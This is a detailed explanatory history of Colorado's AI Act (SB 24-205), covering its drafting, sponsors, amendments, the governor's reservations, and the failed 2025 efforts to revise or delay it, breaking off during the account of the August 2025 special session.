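# Who wrote and who reshaped the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)

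## How the 2024 law was written and what it required

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was a state law meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from discriminating against people in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. Days earlier, Byte Back, the data-privacy blog of the law firm Husch Blackwell, had noted that his signature would make Colorado the first US state to regulate high-risk uses of AI broadly. The law (the "2024 Act") never took effect. The legislature delayed it, then in May 2026 repealed it and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189 (the "2026 Act").

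### What the law required

Most of the 2024 Act depends on two definitions. The enrolled text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* defines a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets any of eight things, or on their cost or terms. The eight are education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A high-risk system is any AI system that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one.

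A substantial factor had to come from an AI system, assist in making the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. The definition expressly included any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision, so an employer could not have avoided the law just by having a manager approve a software ranking of applicants. The Act excluded systems that perform a narrow procedural task. It also excluded a long list of everyday tools, such as spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and spell-checkers, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. The same conditional exemption applied to chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

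The law defined algorithmic discrimination, the harm it targeted, as any condition in which the use of an AI system "results in" unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of their age, race, disability, sex or another protected trait. The word "impact" extended the definition to systems that disfavor a group unintentionally, and "unlawful" tied it to existing civil rights law. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias and its use of a system solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity.

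The law's central requirement was that developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk systems, take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers' duty covered only the uses they intended and had contracted for.

Reasonable care is a loose standard, and a company can't easily tell in advance whether it has met it, so the Act created a rebuttable presumption. If a company did what the Act listed and followed any rules the attorney general wrote, a court would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

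The law mostly required developers to document their high-risk systems. They had to give deployers a statement of each system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, summaries of its training data, its limitations, an account of how they had tested for and reduced discrimination, and any other information deployers needed for their own impact assessments. They also had to post a public summary of their high-risk systems. If a developer learned that a system had caused discrimination, or probably had, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

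A deployer's obligations followed the life of the system:

- It had to run a risk management program, reasonable in light of a recognized framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.
- It had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards. It had to repeat this every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the system.
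- Before a consequential decision, it had to tell the person that a high-risk system was in use, and describe the system in plain language.
- If the decision went against the person, it had to give the main reasons, including how far the system had contributed and what type of data it had used, from what source. The person could correct wrong data and appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review where that was technically feasible.
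- It had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems on its website, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

The law also required anyone who offered an AI system meant to interact with consumers to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. This rule applied whether or not the system was high-risk.

Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, but individuals could not sue over one. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. The presumption and the defense applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. The Act did not limit discrimination claims under other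 laws, and a company could not use its compliance with the Act as a defense against them.

The law partially exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees. They could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and its yearly review, and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. They still had a duty of care and had to provide notices, explanations and appeals, and report to the attorney general. For example, a property management company with twenty employees that screened tenants with purchased software would still have had to explain a refusal and offer an appeal.

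### Who drafted it

Much of this design came out of a multistate project. In the summer of 2023, according to Byte Back, a bipartisan group of lawmakers from nearly thirty states began meeting to learn about AI and coordinate their bills, so that companies would not face a different scheme in every state. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, led the group, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data policy, facilitated it. The group met seven times and heard from AI experts in many fields.

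Afterwards Maroney and Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, coordinated their drafting, and an initial draft went out to interested parties before either state's 2024 session opened. Maroney filed his bill, SB 2, in early February and revised it several times. Rodriguez filed his on April 10. It largely followed the then-current version of SB 2, with some Colorado additions, such as rulemaking power for the attorney general.

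This is the best available evidence on authorship, and it comes from one law firm's blog, written within days of the final vote. The bill itself gives it some indirect support. In the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, a clause on cooperation with the police refers to what a "developer, deployer, or social media platform operator" believes in good faith, but the bill's definitions don't include social media platform operators. The phrase looks like a leftover from another text, though the wording doesn't show which one. The first amendment to the bill replaced it with "other person".

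It is harder to determine whether a company wrote any of the shared language. Workday is the company mentioned in connection with the Connecticut bill. It sells human-resources software to employers, so it had a stake in rules for hiring systems. Byte Back names no company in its history of the drafting, and neither do the Colorado bill texts and amendments. If Workday did supply wording in Connecticut, that wording could plausibly have reached Colorado through the common draft, but this possibility doesn't establish that Workday wrote any line of the 2024 Act.

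Sponsorship is a separate matter from drafting, and for two of the three main sponsors it is most of what the documents show.

Rodriguez is the only sponsor for whom there is clear evidence of both writing and reshaping the bill. He worked on the draft with Maroney, introduced the bill alone, with no House sponsor listed, and put his name to the Senate floor amendment that rewrote it. But he did not write the statutory language by himself. The introduced bill and its main amendments carry the name of Josh Schultz of Legislative Legal Services, the nonpartisan office that turns members' proposals into bill text.

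Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, both Democrats, managed the bill in the House as its prime sponsors there. Their names appear by early May, after the Senate had finished its main rewrite and the bill's structure was in place. Rutinel also sat on the House committee that heard the bill, and Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill* lists him among the members who voted to advance it. One or both of them may well have shaped the House amendments, as prime sponsors usually do, but the official history lists those amendments by number, not by author. The evidence doesn't support calling Titone and Rutinel co-authors of the 2024 Act.

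Byte Back, drawing on the multi-state group and the legislative process, reports that the structure was defended as a balance between basic guardrails for consumers and room for innovation. The drafters pointed to the presumption and the defense, which rewarded companies for reducing risk early, and to the lack of any private right to sue.

### How the text changed between April 10 and May 8

Rodriguez introduced the bill four weeks before the session's last day. Two amendments then replaced everything below the enacting clause. The Senate Judiciary Committee adopted the first, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, on April 24. The second, the General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment*, was Rodriguez's own rewrite on May 2. Smaller amendments followed in both chambers.

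| Provision | April 10, introduced | April 24, Senate committee | May 2, Senate floor | May 8, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | system "materially increases the risk" | same | same | use of system "results in" it |
| Criminal justice | "criminal justice remedy" | sentencing, plea, parole and similar matters | dropped | dropped |
| Essential goods | "essential good or service" | essential utilities | dropped | dropped |
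| General-purpose models | separate section | separate section | dropped | dropped |
| Appeal of an adverse decision | none | yes | yes, but consumer must show an error to get human review | yes |
| Deployers under 50 staff | no exemption | no exemption | partial exemption | partial exemption |
| Enforcement | attorney general and district attorneys | same | attorney general alone | attorney general alone |
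| Main duties begin | July 1, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | February 1, 2026 | February 1, 2026 |

The largest cut was the section on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The introduced bill would have required their developers to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a detailed summary of their training content. Related sections would have required labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. All of this was gone by May 2, and the bill became a law about discrimination. Byte Back attributes the change to a wish to narrow the bill and to concerns that interested parties had raised, including at the Senate committee hearing, but it does not name those parties.

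The committee first made the two broadest kinds of consequential decision more specific. It replaced "a criminal justice remedy" with a list that ran from case assessments through plea analysis to parole and release, and "an essential good or service" with utilities such as heat, water, transportation and internet access. Rodriguez's floor amendment then removed both kinds, which took risk scores in sentencing and parole out of the list of decisions the law covered. Byte Back notes the removals without giving a reason.

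Changing "materially increases the risk" to "results in" in the definition of algorithmic discrimination altered the focus of the whole law. Under the earlier wording, a system could count as discriminatory because it made unlawful treatment appreciably more likely, even if no one had yet suffered it. The new wording required the unlawful treatment or impact itself. It also removed a redundancy, because the duty of care already covered risks of algorithmic discrimination and the old definition had companies guarding against the risk of a risk. Companies benefited most from the change in their reporting duties. A deployer had to notify the attorney general on discovering that its system "has caused algorithmic discrimination", and under the old definition a material rise in risk might have been enough to trigger that.

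Rodriguez's May 2 amendment still had the old wording. The House version with committee amendments, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), has the new wording. The change was therefore made on May 3 or 4, in either the last Senate amendment or one of two that the House committee adopted. All three passed easily. The official history records the vote on each amendment but not who requested it, so it is not known who wrote this change, perhaps the most consequential edit of the session.

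Some changes during the four weeks made the bill stricter, however. The April versions let the attorney general demand a company's documents only when they were relevant to an investigation. The May 2 rewrite dropped that condition, along with a provision that would have let prosecutors give companies 60 days to fix violations during the law's first months. It also tied the presumption of reasonable care to the attorney general's future rules. Under the rewrite, consumers who wanted human review first had to demonstrate a material error or omission, but the bill no longer required this by the final vote. By then, the bill had also replaced companies' right to withhold anything "confidential or proprietary" with a narrower protection, mainly for trade secrets and information that other laws already shield.

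Some industries received favorable terms over the same days. Rodriguez's rewrite treated banks and credit unions as compliant if their regulators already imposed equivalent rules on high-risk AI. It gave insurers a similar test, which the final text made easier to meet. Under that text, an insurer complied with the 2024 Act if it was subject to Colorado's existing statute on insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms. These industries may well have asked for the provisions, but the documents don't confirm it.

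### Pressure from both sides, and the votes

Within the state government, the attorney general's office, under Phil Weiser, worried that the bill was too weak, while the Polis administration wanted a task force instead. Some of the May changes, such as the wider power to demand documents, were in line with Weiser's concern, though there is no evidence that his office requested them. The administration got something like its task force in addition to the law. A separate bill, HB 1468, set up a workgroup to keep studying the provisions, and the start date of February 2026 left a full legislative session to amend them. Byte Back presents this partly as a response to the complaint that lawmakers had rushed.

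Maroney's SB 2 passed the Connecticut Senate on April 24, the same day the Colorado bill cleared its first committee. Governor Ned Lamont then threatened to veto SB 2, and the Connecticut House never voted on it. A main purpose of the multi-state group had been for states to act together, and without Connecticut, Colorado would be acting alone. Rodriguez continued with his bill anyway. When it passed, Polis had still taken no public position on it.

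The bill's last steps came quickly, according to the official bill history, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill 3–2 on April 24. The Senate postponed its floor debate three times, took up Rodriguez's rewrite on May 2, and passed the bill 23–11 on May 3. The House received it that day, and its State, Civic, Military and Veterans Affairs Committee approved it 7–4 on May 4. The full House passed it 41–22, with two members absent, on May 8, the last day of the session.

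Some secondary sources give other figures for the House, probably because it took three recorded votes on the bill on May 8. The votes were 54–9 on permission to offer a late amendment, 51–13 on the amendment itself, and 41–22 on passage. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page on a bill-tracking site, shows the counts of 51 and 54 without saying what the members were voting on, so a reader could easily mistake either for the final tally.

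All nine listed sponsors were Democrats, but the House vote crossed party lines. According to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024), 39 Democrats and two Republicans voted for the bill, and 16 Republicans and six Democrats voted against it. One Democrat, Elisabeth Epps, had already opposed it in committee.

Because the House had amended the bill, it went back to the Senate the same day. Senators accepted the House changes 35–0 and repassed the bill 28–7, with five more votes in favor than on May 3. Even supporters outside the legislature were guarded. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst quoted in Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, called it "a step in the right direction" that would need aggressive enforcement against companies that read it in bad faith. Polis signed the bill nine days after the vote and put his reservations in writing.

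## The governor's reservations and the failed repair of May 2025

When Polis signed the 2024 Act on May 17, 2024, he sent legislators a letter saying he did so "with reservations" and asking them to change the law before it took effect. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that some people at the Capitol had expected a veto, but Polis had already told reporters that the February 2026 start left "ample time for any improvements". Over the following year Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez all promised improvements, but the legislature passed none of them.

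### The signing statement

Polis, an internet entrepreneur before he entered politics, worried most about the burden on companies. He wrote that the law "creates a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in Colorado (quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*), with only narrow exceptions for small deployers.

He also argued that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while this one regulated "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024) quotes his request that legislators reexamine the idea before 2026. His contrast is overstated, because federal employment law has long allowed some claims over practices that unintentionally exclude a protected group, and the 2024 Act covered only treatment or impact that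 was "unlawful". The newer element was the duty to look for such results in advance.

His third concern was that states would each regulate AI differently. He wrote that such a "patchwork" could hold back innovation and competition, and he hoped the law would push Congress to act. If Congress didn't, he wanted the legislature to amend the Act in line with evidence-based recommendations, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The Hill quoted him encouraging the sponsors to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect".

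### The business letters

Business groups began writing to Polis before the final vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on May 7, a day before the House passed the bill. It complained that nobody had studied where existing law left gaps, and warned that compliance costs would keep small firms from using AI. Marshall (2024), writing for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also wanted a veto and proposed strengthening the state's laws on discrimination, fair housing and equal pay instead.

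The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, wrote on May 16 that the lawmaking was "rushed" and that the definition of AI could describe all software. Its most specific complaint was that consumers, who can't tell whether discrimination lay behind a decision, would appeal a decision "simply because it was adverse".

A week after the signing, sixteen organizations sent Polis a joint letter, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). They included the technology trade group TechNet, the Colorado Hospital Association and several associations of lenders and payment companies. They asked for a place on the task force that would study the law and for amendments to "significantly improve" it, a phrase the governor had used. They also complained that Colorado lobbyists often had to watch the amendments to Connecticut's bill to learn what would appear in SB 24-205 a week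 or two later. The complaint supports Byte Back's account of joint drafting, and comes from opponents who had followed the bill through the legislature.

Consumer advocates wanted the law strengthened. Consumer Reports called on legislators to do so while praising Polis for signing it. Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the law's enforcement was weak and its small-business exemption much too broad. Still, he thought the law was as good as he could hope for, since it "basically has its origins in model legislation written by an HR tech company". Workday, the company he was referring to, replied that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. Colorado Newsline also reported that Workday had input into the Connecticut bill. Neither account identifies a provision that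 the company wrote.

### The letter of June 13, 2024

Some 200 business leaders also wrote to the governor, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024). On June 13 Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez answered with an open letter. They accepted that an overly broad definition of AI, combined with disclosure duties, could impose "prohibitively high costs" on Colorado companies, and promised to work on five things:

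- They would refine the definition of AI systems to cover only the "most high-risk" ones.
- They would focus regulation on developers, and spare smaller companies that use AI inside purchased software. The 2024 Act gave deployers a long list of duties of their own.
- They would move from "proactive disclosure" to investigations by the attorney general after the fact. The Act relied on assessments, notices and reports that companies had to produce without being asked.
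- They would make clear that a consumer's right of appeal meant a right to complain to the attorney general. Under the Act, the person appealed to the company that had made the decision.
- They would consider other ways to make the state welcoming to technology companies, especially young ones.

The three also said they were open to delaying the law so that it could match other states' rules.

Rodriguez had won the final vote on the Act only five weeks earlier. If carried out in full, these promises would have removed most of the Act's requirements for deployers, and the supposed clarification of the right of appeal would have replaced it with a different right. But the signers had committed only to a process and had not agreed to any specific wording. The Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, responded by offering to collaborate on repealing the Act.

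### The task force

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force held the formal discussions of the law. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) created it in House Bill 24-1468 by rewriting the statute for an older task force on facial recognition. The task force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists 26 members, with Rodriguez as chair and Titone as vice chair, though the Colorado Sun reported 17. Members from industry included Ruthie Barko of TechNet, Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association and Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Other members included Scherer, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports and Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation.

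The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. In December the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber presented a joint list of demands. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) opened with the June letter. The groups wanted narrower definitions, complaints to the attorney general in place of appeals, and a chance to fix violations before enforcement. They also wanted to end companies' duty to report their own discrimination, to let the attorney general demand documents only with reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and to move the start date to 2027.

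In its report, published in early February 2025, the task force sorted the proposed changes by how close its members were to agreement. They agreed on a "handful of relatively minor" changes, which the report does not name. They thought they could reach agreement on which decisions counted as consequential, exemptions, the documents developers owed deployers, and when companies had to do impact assessments. The definition of algorithmic discrimination was harder to agree on because the groups' positions depended on what duties would follow from it.

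They firmly disagreed about much of the rest: the duty of care, the meaning of "substantial factor", the small-business exemption, the chance to fix violations, trade secrets, the right of appeal, and the attorney general's rulemaking. The task force made no substantive recommendation on any of these and advised everyone to keep talking. Rodriguez assured members that the law would eventually change, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*.

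### What SB 25-318 would have changed

Rodriguez introduced his repair bill on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended, with Titone as its House sponsor. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) shows that he was willing to give up the core of the 2024 Act. The bill would have repealed developers' and deployers' duty of reasonable care, the presumption that went with it, and their duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It would have defined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of existing anti-discrimination law.

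A less conspicuous provision might have mattered as much. It would have limited risk programs, impact assessments and the rights to correct data and appeal to systems that made a decision or were its "principal basis", meaning that a company used the output "without meaningful human involvement". If a manager seriously considered a software ranking of job applicants and had the authority to overrule it, the employer would still have owed the applicants notices and explanations, but the other requirements would not have applied. Under the 2024 Act, the manager's involvement would not have removed those requirements.

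The bill would also have narrowed the right to appeal, allowing appeals only of decisions based on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. Even then, a person could not have appealed if the decision had a preset deadline or if the job had already gone to someone else. These limits would have addressed much of the technology association's complaint of May 2024.

Most duties would have moved from February 1, 2026 to January 1, 2027, when the attorney general's power to enforce the law would also have begun. Notices and explanations to consumers would have started sooner, on May 1, 2026. Several groups would have received exemptions:

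- Deployers with fewer than 500 employees worldwide could have skipped the risk program, impact assessments, corrections, appeals and website statement through March 2028. The limit would then have fallen to 250 employees and, from April 2029, to 100, still twice the 2024 Act's limit of 50. Conditions on how they used the system would have remained.
- Employers that used AI only to recruit outside candidates could have escaped all the deployer duties if they met similar conditions. For the year from April 2026 this would have applied to employers of any size. By April 2030 it would have covered only those with fewer than 15 employees.
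- Developers would have escaped most obligations if they released their model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output) under an open license. So would developers that did not promote their systems for consequential decisions, or whose contracts prohibited that use. Small start-ups would have had lighter paperwork.

Other provisions would have made the law stricter. Impact assessments would have had to cover risks to disabled and pregnant people, and violations of labor and privacy law. Notices would have had to name the system and its developer and explain which aspects of a person it evaluated, and how. A company that could not make accurate disclosures could not have used the system for consequential decisions. The defense for companies that fix their own violations would have applied only if the company acted within seven days and showed that the violation was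 inadvertent, involved no negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 people.

### Why nobody rallied to it

Technology companies had a week to study 36 pages of amendments. Seth Sternberg, a task force member and chief executive of the technology firm Honor, called the bill "a last minute, poorly executed patch" in a text message to The Colorado Sun (2025). TechNet wanted a narrower appeals process, a clearer definition of consequential decisions and more than seven days to fix problems.

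Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association had a narrower objection about fraud. The bill exempted anti-fraud tools only if they played no substantial part in a consequential decision. Such decisions could concern banking transactions, and the bill counted the denial of a service as adverse. Waller concluded that banks would have to notify a customer every time their software blocked a suspicious card payment. The text supports her reading, though a short amendment could probably have fixed the problem.

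Labor did not uniformly oppose the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025), the official record of the hearing, lists Forseth as neutral. She complained that companies would not tell workers and consumers when they were using AI on them, and that industry had rejected a bill written largely to its wishes. The Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association, whose members represent workers, registered against the bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). The entry lists no reason, but the hiring exemption may explain the association's opposition.

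Weiser also found the bill "inadequate". In his written testimony for the hearing, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he argued that developers, who build products for expected uses, should be responsible for impact assessments, and that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. He wanted a one-year delay if legislators could not fix these problems in the days left. A year earlier, his office had worried that the original bill had too few guardrails.

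### The hearing of May 5

The Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee took up the bill late in the morning of Monday, May 5, and finished in under an hour. Rodriguez first handed out amendment L.017, which would have replaced the bill's text. The Colorado Sun reports that he planned to move the law's start date to April 14, 2026. The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025) gives April 1, but April 14 is more likely, since Titone proposed that date in the House the next day.

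Five witnesses then opposed the bill, four for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Morris Saunders asked for a delay to the end of 2026. TechNet, the bankers and another technology trade group asked for amendments. The Colorado Sun reported that Forseth told the committee industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still wasn't satisfied. She blamed technology companies for failing to agree among themselves. When Rodriguez asked Morris Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement, she said she had asked her board the same question. If the board had thought so, she said, the association would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill.

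The 90 percent figure is too high when measured against industry's own list from December. Rodriguez had dropped self-reporting, rewritten the definitions, narrowed appeals and moved most duties to 2027. But he had not sent appeals to the attorney general or required reasonable cause for document demands, and he had made the defense for fixing violations harder to use. He did repeal the duty of care outright, though industry's presentation had mentioned only clarifying it. Forseth's claim about disagreement within industry is better supported. FastDemocracy lists the Colorado Technology Association as opposing the bill, the Colorado Chamber, Amazon and Google as seeking amendments, and the health insurer Cigna as supporting it.

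Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican who had also served on the task force, then moved amendment L.014. The Denver Gazette describes it as a delay to January 2027 and reports that the committee never considered it. The official record, however, shows that it failed 3–4, with Rodriguez and the other three Democrats voting against it. Less than a minute later, Rodriguez moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely, which in Colorado kills it. The motion passed 5–2, with Republican Larry Liston joining the Democrats.

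Rodriguez said afterward that he had tried in good faith to balance consumers and businesses and that "both sides were not happy with the bill". At the end of the session he told reporters that a later date would not have solved the problem, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025). He may also have had a tactical reason for killing the bill. The Denver Gazette noted that if he had sent even a short delay to the Senate floor, senators might have lengthened it to January 2027. Killing the bill kept the February 2026 deadline and the pressure on companies to negotiate.

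### The attempt to delay the law through SB 25-322

The decision seems to have surprised Polis, who told The Colorado Sun that afternoon that he had no update on the bill. Within hours he and Weiser sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the law until January 2027. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. All six were Democrats, and Weiser and Bennet were running against each other to succeed Polis. It was too late to pass a new bill in the ordinary way, so supporters of a delay needed a bill that was still under consideration.

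They chose SB 25-322, a bill about how the attorney general handles consumer protection claims. The 2024 Act was a consumer protection law that the attorney general enforced, so the bill could plausibly include the delay if its title were changed. The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight on Tuesday, May 6, so that it could hold the final vote on Wednesday, the last day of the session.

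Accounts differ on who offered the amendment. Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) credits Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor, while TSS Colorado's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) credits William Lindstedt, another Democrat. TSS Colorado is not neutral, since its publisher, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, had lobbied on SB 25-318. The article also credits Polis with assembling the task force, which the legislature had created. But it quotes Lindstedt's speech for the amendment and includes a photograph captioned as showing him introducing it, so its account is more convincing. Lindstedt told the House that "cooler heads must prevail" and that he didn't want to return for a special session.

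Titone opposed the amendment, arguing that companies had already had plenty of time to prepare and that if legislators kept giving them more, "they're going to try to repeal the law". She proposed April 14, 2026 instead, but the proposal failed. House Majority Leader Monica Duran had obtained permission at about 10:20 p.m. to limit debate to an hour, and the House approved the bill with the January 2027 date on a voice vote some time after 11:30.

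The House debates bills at this stage as a "committee of the whole" and still had to adopt that committee's report, to which members could offer further amendments. Duran moved to end debate and cut off those amendments, but lost 30–34. That vote allowed Titone and Yara Zokaie, a Democrat from Fort Collins, to run out the clock with several amendments they had ready, which Titone talked through slowly.

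At 11:59 Duran interrupted and asked to move the rest of the calendar to Wednesday. According to Colorado Politics, adjourning even a minute after midnight would have ended the House's session a day early, with more than a dozen other bills still waiting. SB 25-322 died, and the act's start date remained February 1, 2026.

Rodriguez said he would bring the parties together again within weeks. Senate Minority Leader Paul Lundeen, a Republican, wanted any special session to take up the AI law, but his counterpart in the House, Rose Pugliese, preferred to leave it to a task force.

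## The August 2025 special session

A state budget shortfall gave Polis another chance to seek the delay he had failed to get in May. The federal tax law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, also reduced Colorado's revenue, because the state bases its income tax on the federal definition of income. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) pointed out later that month that a special session on the budget would also let Polis reopen the 2024 Act. On August 6, he called a special session for August 21.

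### Why Polis added the AI law, and why Rodriguez objected

In a special session, Colorado's legislature may take up only the subjects that the governor lists. In his order, printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), Polis put the budget gap at $783 million, which news reports often rounded to $750 million. The subjects he listed included taxes, health care, food aid and changes to reduce the 2024 Act's costs for businesses and governments. Polis wrote that state agencies would spend nearly $5 million a year to comply and would need extra money in the current budget year because the Act was due to take effect on February 1.

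That cost was less than 1 percent of the gap, so cutting it could not have helped the budget much. Polis had a better argument in the timing, because the next regular session would open on January 14, 2026, 18 days before the law was due to take effect. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora also wanted legislators to stop the law from starting in February. According to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025), they feared losing employers and spending millions of dollars on compliance.

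Rodriguez thought a short session on the budget was the wrong place to take up the AI Act. "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session," he told The Colorado Sun (2025), adding that he had been ready to negotiate all summer and bring a bill in January. He didn't see how legislators could pass a bill in three days, the likely length of the session (Andrews, 2025, *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*).

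Four consumer and labor groups opposed any delay, arguing in a joint brief that it would reward technology companies for shifting their demands. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted a delay, but told Andrews that the chamber's members disagreed about what a "friendly" bill would contain.

### The four bills

| Bill | Sponsors | Main backers | Effect as introduced | First committee |
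|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 25B-004 | Rodriguez, Titone, Jennifer Bacon | unions, consumer and civil rights groups | replace the 2024 Act with disclosure and liability rules | advanced 4–3 |
| HB 25B-1008 | William Lindstedt, Michael Carter, Judy Amabile, Lisa Frizell | Ibotta, Colorado Independent AI Coalition | rely mainly on existing civil rights and consumer law, mostly from 2027 | advanced |
| HB 25B-1009 | House Republicans | none prominent | cover only employment and public safety, from August 2027 | rejected |
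| SB 25B-008 | Mark Baisley | none prominent | repeal the 2024 Act | failed 2–3, then killed 3–2 |

Rodriguez's bill would have removed most of what companies disliked in the 2024 Act. The bill's text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems*, has no duty of reasonable care, no impact assessments and no right of appeal. Instead, before using a system, a deployer would have had to give the affected person a notice naming the product, its version and its developer. Within 30 days after using it, the deployer would have had to send a list of the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced the system's output. The person could then have seen and corrected the data.

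The bill was also broader than the Act in some ways. It covered any system that informed or influenced an important decision, even if the system was not a "substantial factor", and it dropped the partial exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees. It also made developers and deployers jointly liable when the use of a system led to a violation of law.

HB 25B-1008 had sponsors from both parties and the support of Ibotta, a Denver company that runs a shopping app. It would have let the attorney general sue developers and deployers under existing consumer protection law while limiting suits by individuals, according to Axios' *Colorado Dems split on AI regulations ahead of special session* (2025). Lindstedt, who had argued for the delay on the House floor in May, called the bill a "middle ground".

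The two Republican bills had little chance in a Democratic-controlled legislature. According to the Kiowa County Press, HB 25B-1009 would have exempted any business that had fewer than 250 employees or took in less than $5 million a year, along with the governments of towns with fewer than 100,000 people. Baisley's bill would have repealed the Act and affirmed that existing protections applied regardless of the technology a company used. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025) shows that the committee killed it in about ten minutes.

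### From Thursday's hearing to Sunday's deal

On Thursday, August 21, the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee heard SB 25B-004. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 26 witnesses in support, 14 who wanted amendments and three against. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, who had been neutral on Rodriguez's May bill, testified in favor. The Colorado Bankers Association was neutral. The committee exempted banks' anti-fraud tools, in response to the association's complaint from May, and developers of fully open-source systems. It then advanced the bill on a party-line vote.

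The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, where Rodriguez wasn't sure of a majority. On Friday the sponsors of HB 25B-1008 replaced its contents with a delay of the 2024 Act to October 2026. Lindstedt said doing more in a special session was "quite difficult".

On Saturday Rodriguez used his power as majority leader to change the Appropriations Committee. He removed Jeff Bridges, a Democrat who might have voted no, and added Katie Wallace and Mike Weissman, which turned a 4–3 Democratic majority into 5–2. He said the committee's workload required the change, but The Colorado Sun reported that the motive was clearly to advance the AI bill. On Sunday the committee approved the bill 4–3, with Amabile the only Democrat against it. Under the old membership, her vote with the three Republicans would have stopped it.

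In committee that day, Rodriguez made a concession by moving the start date from February to May 2026. He had opposed any delay because he feared it would only prolong the negotiations. The committee also added about $2.7 million in appropriations, so the bill would have cost the state money even though it was meant to simplify the law.

On the Senate floor that evening he gave up the list of twenty characteristics, which critics had called unworkable. Instead, deployers would have described the characteristics that most influenced the output, and where the data came from, to people who asked within 90 days. This would have spared companies from preparing a detailed list after every decision, but a rejected applicant who didn't know to ask would have learned less.

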